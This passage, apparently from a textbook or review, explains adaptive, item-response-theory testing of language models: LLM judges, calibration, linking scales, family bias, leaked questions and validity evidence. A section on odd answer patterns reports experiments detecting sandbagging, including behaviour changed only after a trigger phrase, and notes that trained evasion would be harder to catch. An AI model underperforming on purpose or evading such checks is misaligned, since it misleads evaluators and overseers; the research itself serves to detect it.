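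Agreement among a panel's judges is weak evidence that they are right, because judges with the same bias will agree. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". Nine judges would be equivalent to two independent ones if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44, by the formula for linked answers in an interview.

### Separate agents for asking and grading

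An LLM that writes a question to expose a weakness may expect to find one when it grades the answer. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that tries to prevent this by giving each agent only part of the information. The system looks for mistakes by assistants that answer questions about meetings.

1. A planner reads the results so far and decides what kinds of question to try next. It never sees the meeting transcript.
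2. A writer turns the plan into questions about the transcript.
3. A checking step rejects questions that are unnatural or that the transcript can't answer.
4. The assistant answers.
5. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. It sees only the transcript, the question and the answer.

A score of 3 or less on either scale counts as a failure. With 200 questions per transcript, the system found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when it chose question types at random and 4.5% when it wrote all the questions at once. The planner's use of feedback therefore increased the number of failures the judge reported.

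Adaptive choice can magnify grading errors in a search for failures, because the examiner asks more of the questions that the judge most often marks as failures. An ability test instead looks for questions that the target model has an even chance of getting right, so later questions tend to correct a wrong grade. Suppose an assistant fails 5% of questions about who said what and never fails questions about numbers, but the judge wrongly reports a failure in 10% of its answers about numbers. The planner would learn to ask about numbers. The reported failure rate would then rise from 5% to 10%, even though the assistant had answered all the number questions correctly.

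Khairy and colleagues tested their judge on 90 answers from meetings they had not used to develop it. It found 81% of the failures, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. But the researchers had deliberately made many of these answers worse, and a larger share of the judge's reports will be false when failures are rarer. If an assistant fails 5% of the time, and the judge finds 81% of those failures but also reports 2% of good answers as failures, about a third of its reports will be false.

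The researchers also gave five models the 1,047 questions that had produced failures, and the judge recorded failures by all five on 124 of them. These may be the hardest questions, as Khairy and colleagues believe, but a judge that misread the transcript would produce the same result, so they are a good place to start looking for the judge's mistakes.

GPT-5.2 filled the separate roles of planner, writer and judge, and the main target was GPT-5.2-chat. Hiding the plan keeps the planner's expectations from the judge, but the judge may still favor a closely related model's style or share its misunderstandings. Khairy and colleagues address part of this problem by using three Claude judges to set the correct scores for the 90 test answers. A stronger safeguard would be to rerun the search with a judge from another model family and check whether it finds the same failures.

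### Checks that don't depend on a judge

When a program can check the result, the grade doesn't depend on the judge's taste. SecProbe grades software repairs this way, although an expert found 8 of 100 passing repairs incomplete. If about a fifth of repairs pass, the tests accept roughly 2% of bad repairs, which would raise an adaptive estimate by only 0.04. Programs can't check most free-text answers, so an evaluator who uses only questions that programs can grade may leave out much of the ability being measured.

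A reference answer from a reliable source helps with factual questions. The judge then only has to decide whether the target model's answer matches the reference, and the source's mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the model's. A reference helps less when several answers are acceptable, because the judge may fail a good answer that differs from it.

For everything else, people need to check a sample of the grades. The sample should include answers from models both related and unrelated to the judge, because an overall error rate can hide favouritism. Suppose the judge passes 15% of wrong answers from related models and 5% of those from unrelated models. With 100 wrong answers from each group, the standard error of this 10-point difference would be about 4 points, small enough to detect the difference.

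A single adaptive test is too short to measure the examiner's grading error rate precisely. With 45 questions it produces about 22 wrong answers, and an error rate of 10% measured on 22 answers has a standard error of more than 6 points. An evaluator therefore has to combine answers from several related models or collect extra answers to check, which uses up some of the saving from the shorter test. The people who check the answers will also disagree at times. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained readers gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs of answers.

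## Comparing models that answered different questions

Models are easy to compare on a fixed test set because they all answer the same questions. In an adaptive test, two models may have few questions in common, so comparing them depends on the difficulty the examiner assigned to each question.

Suppose two models each answer half of their items correctly. The examiner rates the first model's items at a difficulty of 1 and the second's at −1, so the ability estimates are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If the examiner has overrated the first set by 0.5, its true difficulty is 0.5 and the true gap is 1.5. Both models still score 50% and the standard errors don't change, so the mistake doesn't show in the test results. If the ability estimates had been 0.2 and −0.2, the same mistake would have put the two models in the wrong order.

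On a fixed set, both models would have answered the overrated items, so both estimates would have been 0.5 too high and the difference between them would have been correct.

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT partly because it lets researchers directly compare AI systems that answered different items. This works if the calibration is sound, common items or common models link separate calibrations, and the items work the same way across model families.

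### Putting two calibrations on one scale

A calibration usually sets the average ability of its own models to 0, so a model with an ability of 0 in a calibration on weak models is less able than one with an ability of 0 in a calibration on strong models.

Linking converts one scale into the other. If the same models answered all the items, their responses can be used to link the scales, as Li and colleagues did for ATLAS, whose items they calibrated in separate subsets. Otherwise, the two tests must share some items, called anchor items.

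Suppose that 20 anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, but −0.3 and 0.8 on the new one. The conversion has the form

old = A × new + B

where A is the ratio of the standard deviations, 1/0.8 = 1.25, and B makes the averages match: 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.3) = 0.875. A model with an ability of 1 on the new scale has an ability of about 2.1 on the old one.

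An anchor distorts the conversion between scales if its difficulty has changed, for instance because the question leaked. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a remedy that fits the conversion, drops the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and fits it again, up to five times. This removes a few bad anchors, but it can't detect when most of the anchors have become easier together, because that change looks like a difference between the scales.

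In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested anchors on benchmark collections that grow over time. They calibrated each new dataset while keeping the earlier anchors' parameters fixed, so nobody had to rerun old models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted full scores within 2 to 3 percentage points. On a leaderboard of six datasets, its rankings correlated at 0.94 with the full rankings, the same as when the researchers re-estimated everything at each step. A random sample of 100 questions reached 0.91, so most of that accuracy came just from asking 100 questions.

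Linking two tests through the models that took both requires more shared models than evaluators usually have. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of a test by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The test estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a 16-fold increase to a 28-fold increase.

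With seven systems, the 95% interval for that slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 common systems, or fewer if the evaluator chose systems from across the whole range of scores.

### How many models a calibration needs

Psychologists developed the standard IRT methods for exams with thousands of test-takers. AI benchmarks have many more items and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities often cluster.

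Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied these differences by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). They took item parameters and ability distributions from six LLM benchmarks, generated artificial answers under three IRT models, and tried to recover the original values. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

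The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scale could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator using one of these faster tools may therefore get a difficulty estimate for every item without any warning that the estimates are poor.

When the models used for calibration cluster in ability, the difficulty of items that fall between the clusters is hard to estimate. If the weak models are near −1 and the strong ones near 2, an item that nearly all the weak models fail and nearly all the strong ones pass could have a difficulty of 0 or 1. An adaptive test would use that item for a model of middling ability, even though its difficulty within that range is uncertain.

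The number of reference models needed varies between benchmarks. Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 models on the six-dataset leaderboard and reliable ones with about 100. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, 25 were enough.

Discrimination estimates need special care. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. As a check, they split the models into two random halves, calibrated the items separately on each half, and picked the 25 most discriminating items from the first. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised the figure to 68%.

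Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a well-matched item with 68% of its calibrated discrimination provides only 46% of the information the formula predicts, and one with 28% provides 8%. If a test's reported standard error is 0.3, the true one would be at least 0.44 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. This split-half check requires no new answers, so any evaluator with a calibrated item bank can run it.

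Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used the simpler Rasch model to estimate item difficulty from only nine models, each of which attempted every item 40 times. When they left out one model and recalibrated, the typical item's estimated difficulty changed by about 0.1 units, but one item in twenty changed by at least 0.34 to 0.52 units, depending on the category. The typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times what random variation in the answers would produce. Repeated attempts make each model's pass rate more precise, but they don't make the nine models more representative of other models.

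### Models beyond the calibrated range

An adaptive examiner is most useful for a new model that is too strong for existing tests, but its calibration is weakest for such models. Hofmann and colleagues warn of this problem in Fluid Benchmarking. Items that none of its 102 calibration models answered correctly all get practically the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A model stronger than those 102 quickly reaches these items, and the examiner can no longer match questions to the model's ability.

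The strong model still gets a score, and a model that answers more of these items correctly will usually rank higher. But the size of the gap between two such models' scores means little, because the items' estimated difficulties come mostly from the calibration's assumptions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular recalibration with newer models.

Wang, Yu and Zhang tried to extend the scale to new models that fall outside it. Their system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, first runs a formula-driven adaptive test on calibrated anchor items. If the new model appears to be out of range, the system searches for new questions that the model passes about half the time. It then runs the nine reference models on those questions to place the questions on the existing scale.

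The researchers tested five models from other families. For models within the reference range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on all anchor items by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average, depending on the category. The table shows three cases outside the range. The first two are for refusal of harmful requests, and the third is for resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

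| Model | Reference range | All anchors | Adaptive test | All anchors plus new items | Adaptive test plus new items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

Adding about 50 new questions narrowed the gap between Falcon's two estimates from 1.31 units to 0.16. It halved the gap for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and barely changed it for phi-4. The published standard errors for the estimates with new questions are between 0.02 and 0.05, far too small to explain the gaps of more than half a unit that remain for those two models. These standard errors were calculated as if the questions' difficulties were known exactly.

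The reference models are too weak to calibrate such hard questions well, which is part of the problem. At a difficulty of 3.2, the best of them would pass about one attempt in ten. Forty attempts give a usable pass rate, but we can only convert it into a difficulty by assuming that the response curve keeps its shape for questions far above the reference models' level.

In the third case, an examiner that looked only at the adaptive estimate of 1.78 would miss the problem and have no reason to ask new questions, because that estimate lies inside the reference range.

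### Items that favour one model family

Even a well-calibrated item may be easier for one family of models than for another of the same ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. It matters less on a fixed test than on an adaptive one, because both families answer the same items.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched five benchmarks for items on which equally able models from different families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) performed differently. They kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. As a control, they drew random halves with the same mix.

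The overall rankings changed little, but many pairs of models from different families swapped places when their full scores were within one percentage point of each other. On MMLU, 40.7% of these pairs did, compared with 16.3% for a typical random half. The effect appeared on all five benchmarks except WinoGrande.

No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and a blind review of the questions' content found no explanation. Zheng and Yang warn that the questions they kept may not be a better test, because a difference between families may reflect a real difference in skill.

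If items randomly favour or disfavour a model family, the effect is minor for an adaptive test with a standard error of 0.3. When these item effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, they average out to about 0.07 over 45 items. They don't average out if the examiner gives one family many items biased in the same direction, as it might if a related model wrote them all. An evaluator can look for this bias by calibrating the items on several families and comparing each item's difficulty between them.

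### One score for several abilities

A single ability scale also assumes that all the items measure the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight safety benchmarks measured at least three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variation in the models' benchmark abilities, while a single factor explained 47%.

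Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give credit for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlated with ability on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. If a test set consists mostly of harmful requests, a model can raise its average "safety" score just by refusing more often. Models' truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly they refused requests.

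In an adaptive test, combining different abilities into one score can make two identical models look different. Suppose both have a refusal strictness of 1 and a truthfulness of −1. If the examiner gives one model mostly refusal items and the other mostly truthfulness items, the first will score near 1 and the second near −1. The examiner must either give both models the same proportion of each kind of item or report the abilities separately.

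Separate scores are often the easier choice. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than either a calibration with several abilities or one with a single ability across all six benchmarks. Ai2, the institute behind Fluid Benchmarking, has since developed BenchMIRT, which is meant to separate several capabilities within one benchmark.

### Answer patterns that don't fit

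A model that passes very hard items but fails easy ones may have an ordinary score and still deserve a closer look. It may have memorised some answers, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately changing its behaviour during a test. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern of answers is at the model's estimated ability. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

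l = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

It then subtracts the expected value of l at that ability from l and divides the difference by the standard deviation of l. A strongly negative result means the answers fit the model's ability badly.

The researchers tested this on 196 HarmBench items by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the statistic detected 90% of cases where the instruction applied to only one category of harm, and 97% where it applied only after a trigger phrase.

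It caught 35% of cases where the model became more cautious on every item, because such a model looks like a normal one with a different ability. Comparing the model with its earlier ability estimate, using 40 items, caught 84% of these cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a model trained to evade the checks would probably be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

Person-fit statistics work poorly in an adaptive test. When a model has a 95% chance of passing an item, a pass adds −0.05 to l and a failure adds −3.0, so an unexpected failure stands out. When the chance is 50%, a pass and a failure each add −0.69. An adaptive examiner tries to choose items that the model has about a 50% chance of passing, which makes almost all answer patterns equally probable. To detect odd patterns, the examiner has to include some items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model.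 The comparison with an earlier ability estimate doesn't have this limitation.

### What to freeze, log and repeat

A score depends on more than the target model. Costa lists the benchmark and its version, the prompt, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. With an LLM examiner, the score also depends on the examiner's model version, prompt and random choices. A change to any of these can change a question, and the answer to that question changes the questions that follow.

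| Part of the test | Freeze | Log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | Version, system prompt, tools, token limit | Date, provider, complete answers |
| Examiner | Model version, prompt, sampling settings | Every question, the alternatives considered, the random seed |
| Items | Wording, answer key, difficulty, discrimination | Bank version, calibration models and their answers |
| Grading | Judge version, criteria | Each raw grade and any later correction |
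| Scoring | Response model, starting assumption, stopping rule | The estimate and standard error after each answer |

Anyone with the answers and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can rerun a formula-driven test and get the same sequence of questions. An LLM examiner running on a company's servers may not repeat its choices even with identical settings, so the log has to contain the questions.

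A complete log also makes some mistakes easy to fix. In the example at the start of this section, an evaluator who later learned that the first set's difficulty had been rated too high could correct the rating and recalculate the gap as 1.5 without asking another question. But the evaluator couldn't tell from the log which questions the examiner would have asked if the model had answered differently.

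An evaluator can't fully control whether a hosted model stays frozen, because the provider may change it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest comparing the model's current answers with stored ones. They retested 16 hosted models on 500 chosen items each and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Even an unchanged model gives some different answers when retested, so the evaluator first has to measure this normal variation. The same check could reveal a change in the examiner. An examiner with downloadable weights avoids the problem, since the evaluator can store a copy.

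Measuring how much the examiner's choices affect the result requires running the whole test again. If repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of 0.45 when the reported standard error is 0.3, the extra variation is √(0.45² − 0.3²), or about 0.34. Five runs on one model give only a very rough figure, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Two runs on each of 20 models narrow that range to 0.8–1.4 times.

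Some of the repeats should use slightly different prompts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests LLM judges this way, using typos, extra line breaks and paraphrases to check whether the scores still reflect the same underlying quality. Repeats can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as wrong difficulty values in the item bank.

### Leaked and overused questions

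Protection against memorisation is one of the best arguments for an examiner that writes its own items, but the protection is incomplete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the questions on a test from the process that generates them. New questions from the same process make earlier leaks useless, but a developer who sees enough questions can learn what kind to expect and train for it.

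Examiners that reuse a bank face a more immediate risk, because adaptive selection concentrates on a small part of it. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item. With right-or-wrong scoring and no randomness, the number of possible items at most doubles with each question. The first five questions of every test therefore come from at most 31 items, however large the bank is. ATLAS spreads use more widely by choosing at random among several good items.

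Adaptive tests for people have the same weakness, since candidates can remember questions and pass them on. Zhuang and colleagues cite a statistical method for detecting candidates who knew items in advance. When an AI system is tested, a company that runs the target model on its own servers receives the full text of every question, so nobody has to remember it.

Leaked items inflate an adaptive score just as a judge that passes wrong answers does. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions it receives and answers the rest normally, a long test with a = 1 overestimates its ability by 0.92 units. The error may be smaller in practice, because the inflated estimate leads the test to select harder items, which fewer earlier models have seen.

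Wrong answer keys can help expose memorisation. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find probable labelling errors in seven benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This suggests that its training data included the benchmark or something very like it, although Land and Bikel can't tell whether this was accidental.

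Even if the questions are secret, a developer can learn about them by submitting many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score. The textbook chapter describes the Ladder algorithm, which publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. This reveals much less about the hidden questions, but it withholds small differences that an honest developer might want to see.

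Keeping test questions secret conflicts with the need for a public log. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question, which lets outsiders check how each question performs. An evaluator can do both by giving auditors access to the questions still in use, then publishing the questions and answers after retiring them.

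### A fixed core beside the adaptive part

Many of these problems are easier to manage if every model also answers the same small, fixed set of items. These shared items serve as anchors for linking, allow a direct comparison that doesn't depend on the examiner's choices, and include enough easy and hard questions to reveal an odd pattern of answers.

The core adds little to the length of the test. Suppose it has 20 items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2. A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 units of information. For a model with an ability of 0, the core provides about 3.8 units, and 30 well-matched adaptive items provide the rest. The total is 50 items, compared with 45 without the core. A model with an ability of 2 needs 55. The core items can also run in parallel before the adaptive part begins, and the results give that part a better starting estimate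 of the model's ability.

Comparing ability estimates from the core and the adaptive items can show that the examiner's difficulty estimates are wrong, but only across many models. For a model of average ability, the standard error is 0.51 for the core estimate, 0.37 for the estimate from 30 adaptive items, and 0.63 for the difference between them. A shift of 0.5 in the adaptive items' difficulties would therefore be undetectable with one model. Averaging the difference over 20 such models reduces its standard error to 0.14, which would make the same shift clear.

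The core items should cover the whole range of difficulty. When Habba and colleagues chose anchor items only for their high discrimination, their predictions became much less accurate, because those items clustered in a narrow part of the range.

Every model is tested on the core, so it is the part most likely to leak. An evaluator can replace a few items at a time and use the remaining ones to link the old version to the new. Each link adds error. If 15 items remain and each has an independent difficulty error of 0.3 in both calibrations, one link has an uncertainty of about 0.11 units, and a chain of nine links has an uncertainty of about 0.33. The evaluator can check whether the scale has drifted by occasionally rerunning a few older models, if they are still available.

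## What would show that an examiner measures ability

A score can be precise, repeatable and comparable between models and still not measure the ability it is named after. A "reasoning" score might mostly reflect knowledge, or skill at following formatting rules. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article about tests of people, that validity is a property of a score's meaning and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. An adaptive test could therefore be valid for comparing two models' medical knowledge but not for deciding whether either should advise patients.

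Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a method in which the evaluator writes down every inference between the answers and the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each one. Bolder conclusions need more evidence, and evidence that supports an interpretation of a score doesn't automatically justify acting on that score.

Truong and Koyejo adopt a stricter definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Both definitions call for much of the same evidence, but Borsboom's gives less weight to prediction, because a score can predict success without measuring the ability.

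### From the answers to a decision

Suppose an LLM examiner gives a coding agent a security repair ability of 1.2, and a company concludes that the agent can fix its software. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The grader scored the agent's repairs correctly.
2. The tasks represent security repair, and success on them doesn't depend much on anything else.
3. Other tasks of the same kind would have given about the same estimate.
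4. Agents with higher estimates do better at the company's own repairs.

The first claim can fail because the grading is inconsistent. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a test in which AI models grade other AI models on nine dimensions. The paper reports preliminary values of Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when the parts of a score rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. Alpha was 0.903 for "knowledge transfer" but only 0.008 for "complexity handling", so a complexity score from this test may be mostly noise. But a high alpha doesn't prove that the grades are right, because a judge that always rewards long answers is also consistent.

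Messick describes two ways for the second claim to fail. A test can leave out part of the ability, or it can reward something else. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never ask for a haiku. An LLM examiner that writes its own questions could leave similar gaps.

Scores on the simple deduction questions in the bAbI benchmark seem to depend partly on which animal a model is inclined to name, and not only on its ability to deduce. In these questions, a model is told, for example, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports an analysis that grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer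 "wolf" fell into another.

The third claim fails when the test questions share a quirk that other questions lack. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME mathematics contest, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. An evaluator checking an LLM examiner's estimate should include questions from a different writer, because questions written by one model may share a quirk.

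People often assume the fourth claim without testing it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of AI legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real sources. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds mainly argues that the four claims can each have good evidence and still not support the conclusion, because the evidence may concern different things. For example, people might have checked the grader on answers from a fixed test, but an adaptive test asks more questions at the edge of a model's ability, where the grader may be less accurate. Similarly, a study of an agent working alone can't show how well it works with a programmer who reviews its changes.

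### How well existing benchmarks support their claims

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The 53% is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better reflected what users want. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so all these figures are approximate.

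Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks' labels match what they measure, using the answers of 53 models to 56 benchmarks. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers first with a single ability for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better.

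| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.062 |

The gains are on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference, but it showed no sign that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different abilities. Desai and colleagues caution that a strong general ability may be hiding a real difference between the two.

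Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. BBQ is a test of social bias, but models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resemble their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that fails to notice that there isn't enough information to tell.

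Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to rank models similarly when they used an LLM judge. Once the researchers accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject were no more alike than benchmarks on different subjects. Two LLM examiners could therefore agree about a model because they grade in the same way rather than because they measure the same ability.

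### What each kind of evidence can establish

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Kane warned against treating one easily collected kind of evidence as a complete answer. Most of the evidence for LLM examiners has been fairly easy to collect. Researchers checked AgentCAT against simulated students, SecProbe against estimates from its own full set of tasks, TestAgent against people's answers to the full question bank, and JudgeAgent by seeing whether its advice raised scores. None of these checks used work done outside a test.

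The table ranks five kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest support for the claim that a score measures a useful ability.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery of a known ability in simulation | The estimator works if models answer as the simulation assumes | Whether real models answer that way |
| Agreement with the full item bank | The short test gives nearly the same result as the long one | Whether the long one measures the stated ability |
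| Prediction of unseen answers | The estimate holds for other items of the same kind | Which ability the items measure |
| Agreement with experts | The items cover the subject and the grades match professional judgement | Whether success on the items carries over to work |
| Prediction of real work | The score is useful for predicting that work | Why it predicts it |

Researchers often support an adaptive test by showing that its results agree with those from the full question bank, but this evidence is easy to overrate. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, ability estimates from the short medical test correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Suppose the full bank's estimates correlate at only 0.4 with the quality of a model's advice to patients. The short test's estimates must then correlate with that quality at between 0.25 and 0.54, and very close to 0.4 if the two tests differ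 only by random error. The short test costs much less to run, but it predicts the quality of a model's medical advice only about as well as the full bank does.

A short test also inherits the bank's wrong answer keys, missing topics and shortcuts. An examiner that avoids mislabelled questions may agree less with the full bank, because the bank's scores include those questions. Judging examiners only by agreement with the bank would penalise this improvement.

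*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four commonsense benchmarks predict how well 23 models do on eight related tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. Two of the four, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, are among the benchmarks that ATLAS shortened. With model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks accounted for, the commonsense scores improved prediction most clearly on two tasks. The improvement was smaller or less consistent on four tasks, and the scores helped little on the other two. Repaired versions of the benchmarks, with bad questions removed or reworded, did not predict substantially better. Some of the eight tasks had very few questions (one had 31), so noise may explain part of the weak prediction.

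Experts can check whether a test covers its subject. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, reports a validation study with 221 practitioners in 45 countries, including teachers and assessment specialists. Such practitioners can recognise a good answer about teaching, but they can't tell from the answer alone whether students would learn more.

A score may predict real work only because it tracks models' release dates. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind models' scores. A test that only looked up each model's release date would therefore correlate at about 0.71 with that factor. An evaluator has to show that an examiner's score predicts real work better than release date does.

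Changing a model's ability on purpose gives stronger evidence about causes than any correlation between different models, so it would come closer to meeting Borsboom's requirement. Messick recommends this kind of experiment for tests of people, such as checking that knowledge scores rise after teaching. An evaluator could train a copy of a model on tax law and test both versions. The trained copy should score higher on tax law and about the same on chemistry.

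### An experiment to isolate the language model's contribution

Comparisons of LLM examiners with simpler tests often change several things at once. If an LLM chooses the questions, writes them and grades the answers, a better result doesn't show which of these jobs it did well. An experiment could separate the effects of choosing and writing by having an LLM do both, only the choosing, only the writing, or neither.

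| | Stored items | New items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula chooses | Standard adaptive test | Formula sets the topic and difficulty, and an LLM writes the item |
| LLM chooses | LLM picks an item from the bank | LLM decides what to ask and writes the item |

The formula should also spread its questions across topics, so that the LLM can't outperform it just by covering the topics better. The experiment needs a fixed test set with the same spread of topics and difficulties, scored by estimated ability, to show whether adapting the questions helps at all.

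All versions should use the same response model and the same independent grader. Software tests or people make the best graders. If the grader has to be an LLM, it should come from a model family that neither writes questions nor takes the test, and it shouldn't know which version produced a question. The calibration models, the examiner and anyone tuning its prompts should have no access to results from the target model's family. Gevers and Daelemans used a similar safeguard when they fitted their predictions on five model families and tested them on the sixth, holding out each family in turn.

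Each version should get the same total budget, including calibration of new items, so that a version using a formula that needs little compute can ask more questions. Several runs per target model would show how much of a result comes from the examiner's random choices.

Researchers then compare how well each version predicts an outcome outside all the tests. For coding agents, this could be the share of an agent's changes that the maintainers of real projects accept without knowing which agent wrote them. No one should use those results to build or tune an examiner.

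Suppose the typical errors in predicting the acceptance rate, in percentage points, are as follows.

| | Stored items | New items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula chooses | 12 | 9 |
| LLM chooses | 12 | 9 |

New items reduce the error by 3 points and the LLM's choices don't help, so the evaluator should have the LLM write questions and let the formula choose them. If the bottom right figure were 6 instead, the LLM's choices would help only when it could also write the questions, which would be good evidence for a full LLM examiner. If the fixed set also had an error of 9 or less, neither kind of adaptive test would be worth its extra complexity.

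The LLM's lead would point to favouritism if it appeared only when the LLM graded the answers itself, or only for models related to it. If the LLM versions agreed more closely with the full bank but predicted acceptance no better, they would only be better at reproducing the old test.

The experiment should also measure at least two abilities, such as repairing code and explaining it. Different examiners' scores for the same ability should agree more closely than one examiner's scores for different abilities. Otherwise, the scores reflect the examiner more than the target model. Desai and colleagues took this idea from a 1959 method for validating psychological tests. However, existing benchmarks rarely vary the ability and the testing method separately enough to apply the 1959 method in full.

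Finding enough target models would be difficult. Suppose one version's scores correlate at 0.8 with the acceptance rate, another's correlate at 0.7, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9 with each other. A study would then need about 66 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the models are related. AutoJudger's main comparison used 17 models, and GETA's used eight.

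The researchers should also fix their hypotheses and statistical methods in advance. Zhu fixed the hypotheses, set a threshold of 15 percentage points for one of them, measured 14.9 and reported a failure. But Zhu had not fixed the prediction method for another test, which compared describing models by several abilities with describing them by one. Using several abilities predicted held-out scores on work-related benchmarks better with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

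### Different uses need different evidence

A developer looking for weaknesses needs confirmed failures rather than an ability estimate. A person or program has to confirm each failure, and further questions of the same kind have to show that it wasn't a fluke. An LLM examiner is worth using for this if it finds more distinct, confirmed failures than random questioning does for the same money. The share of its questions that a model fails isn't a normal failure rate, because the examiner was searching for failures.

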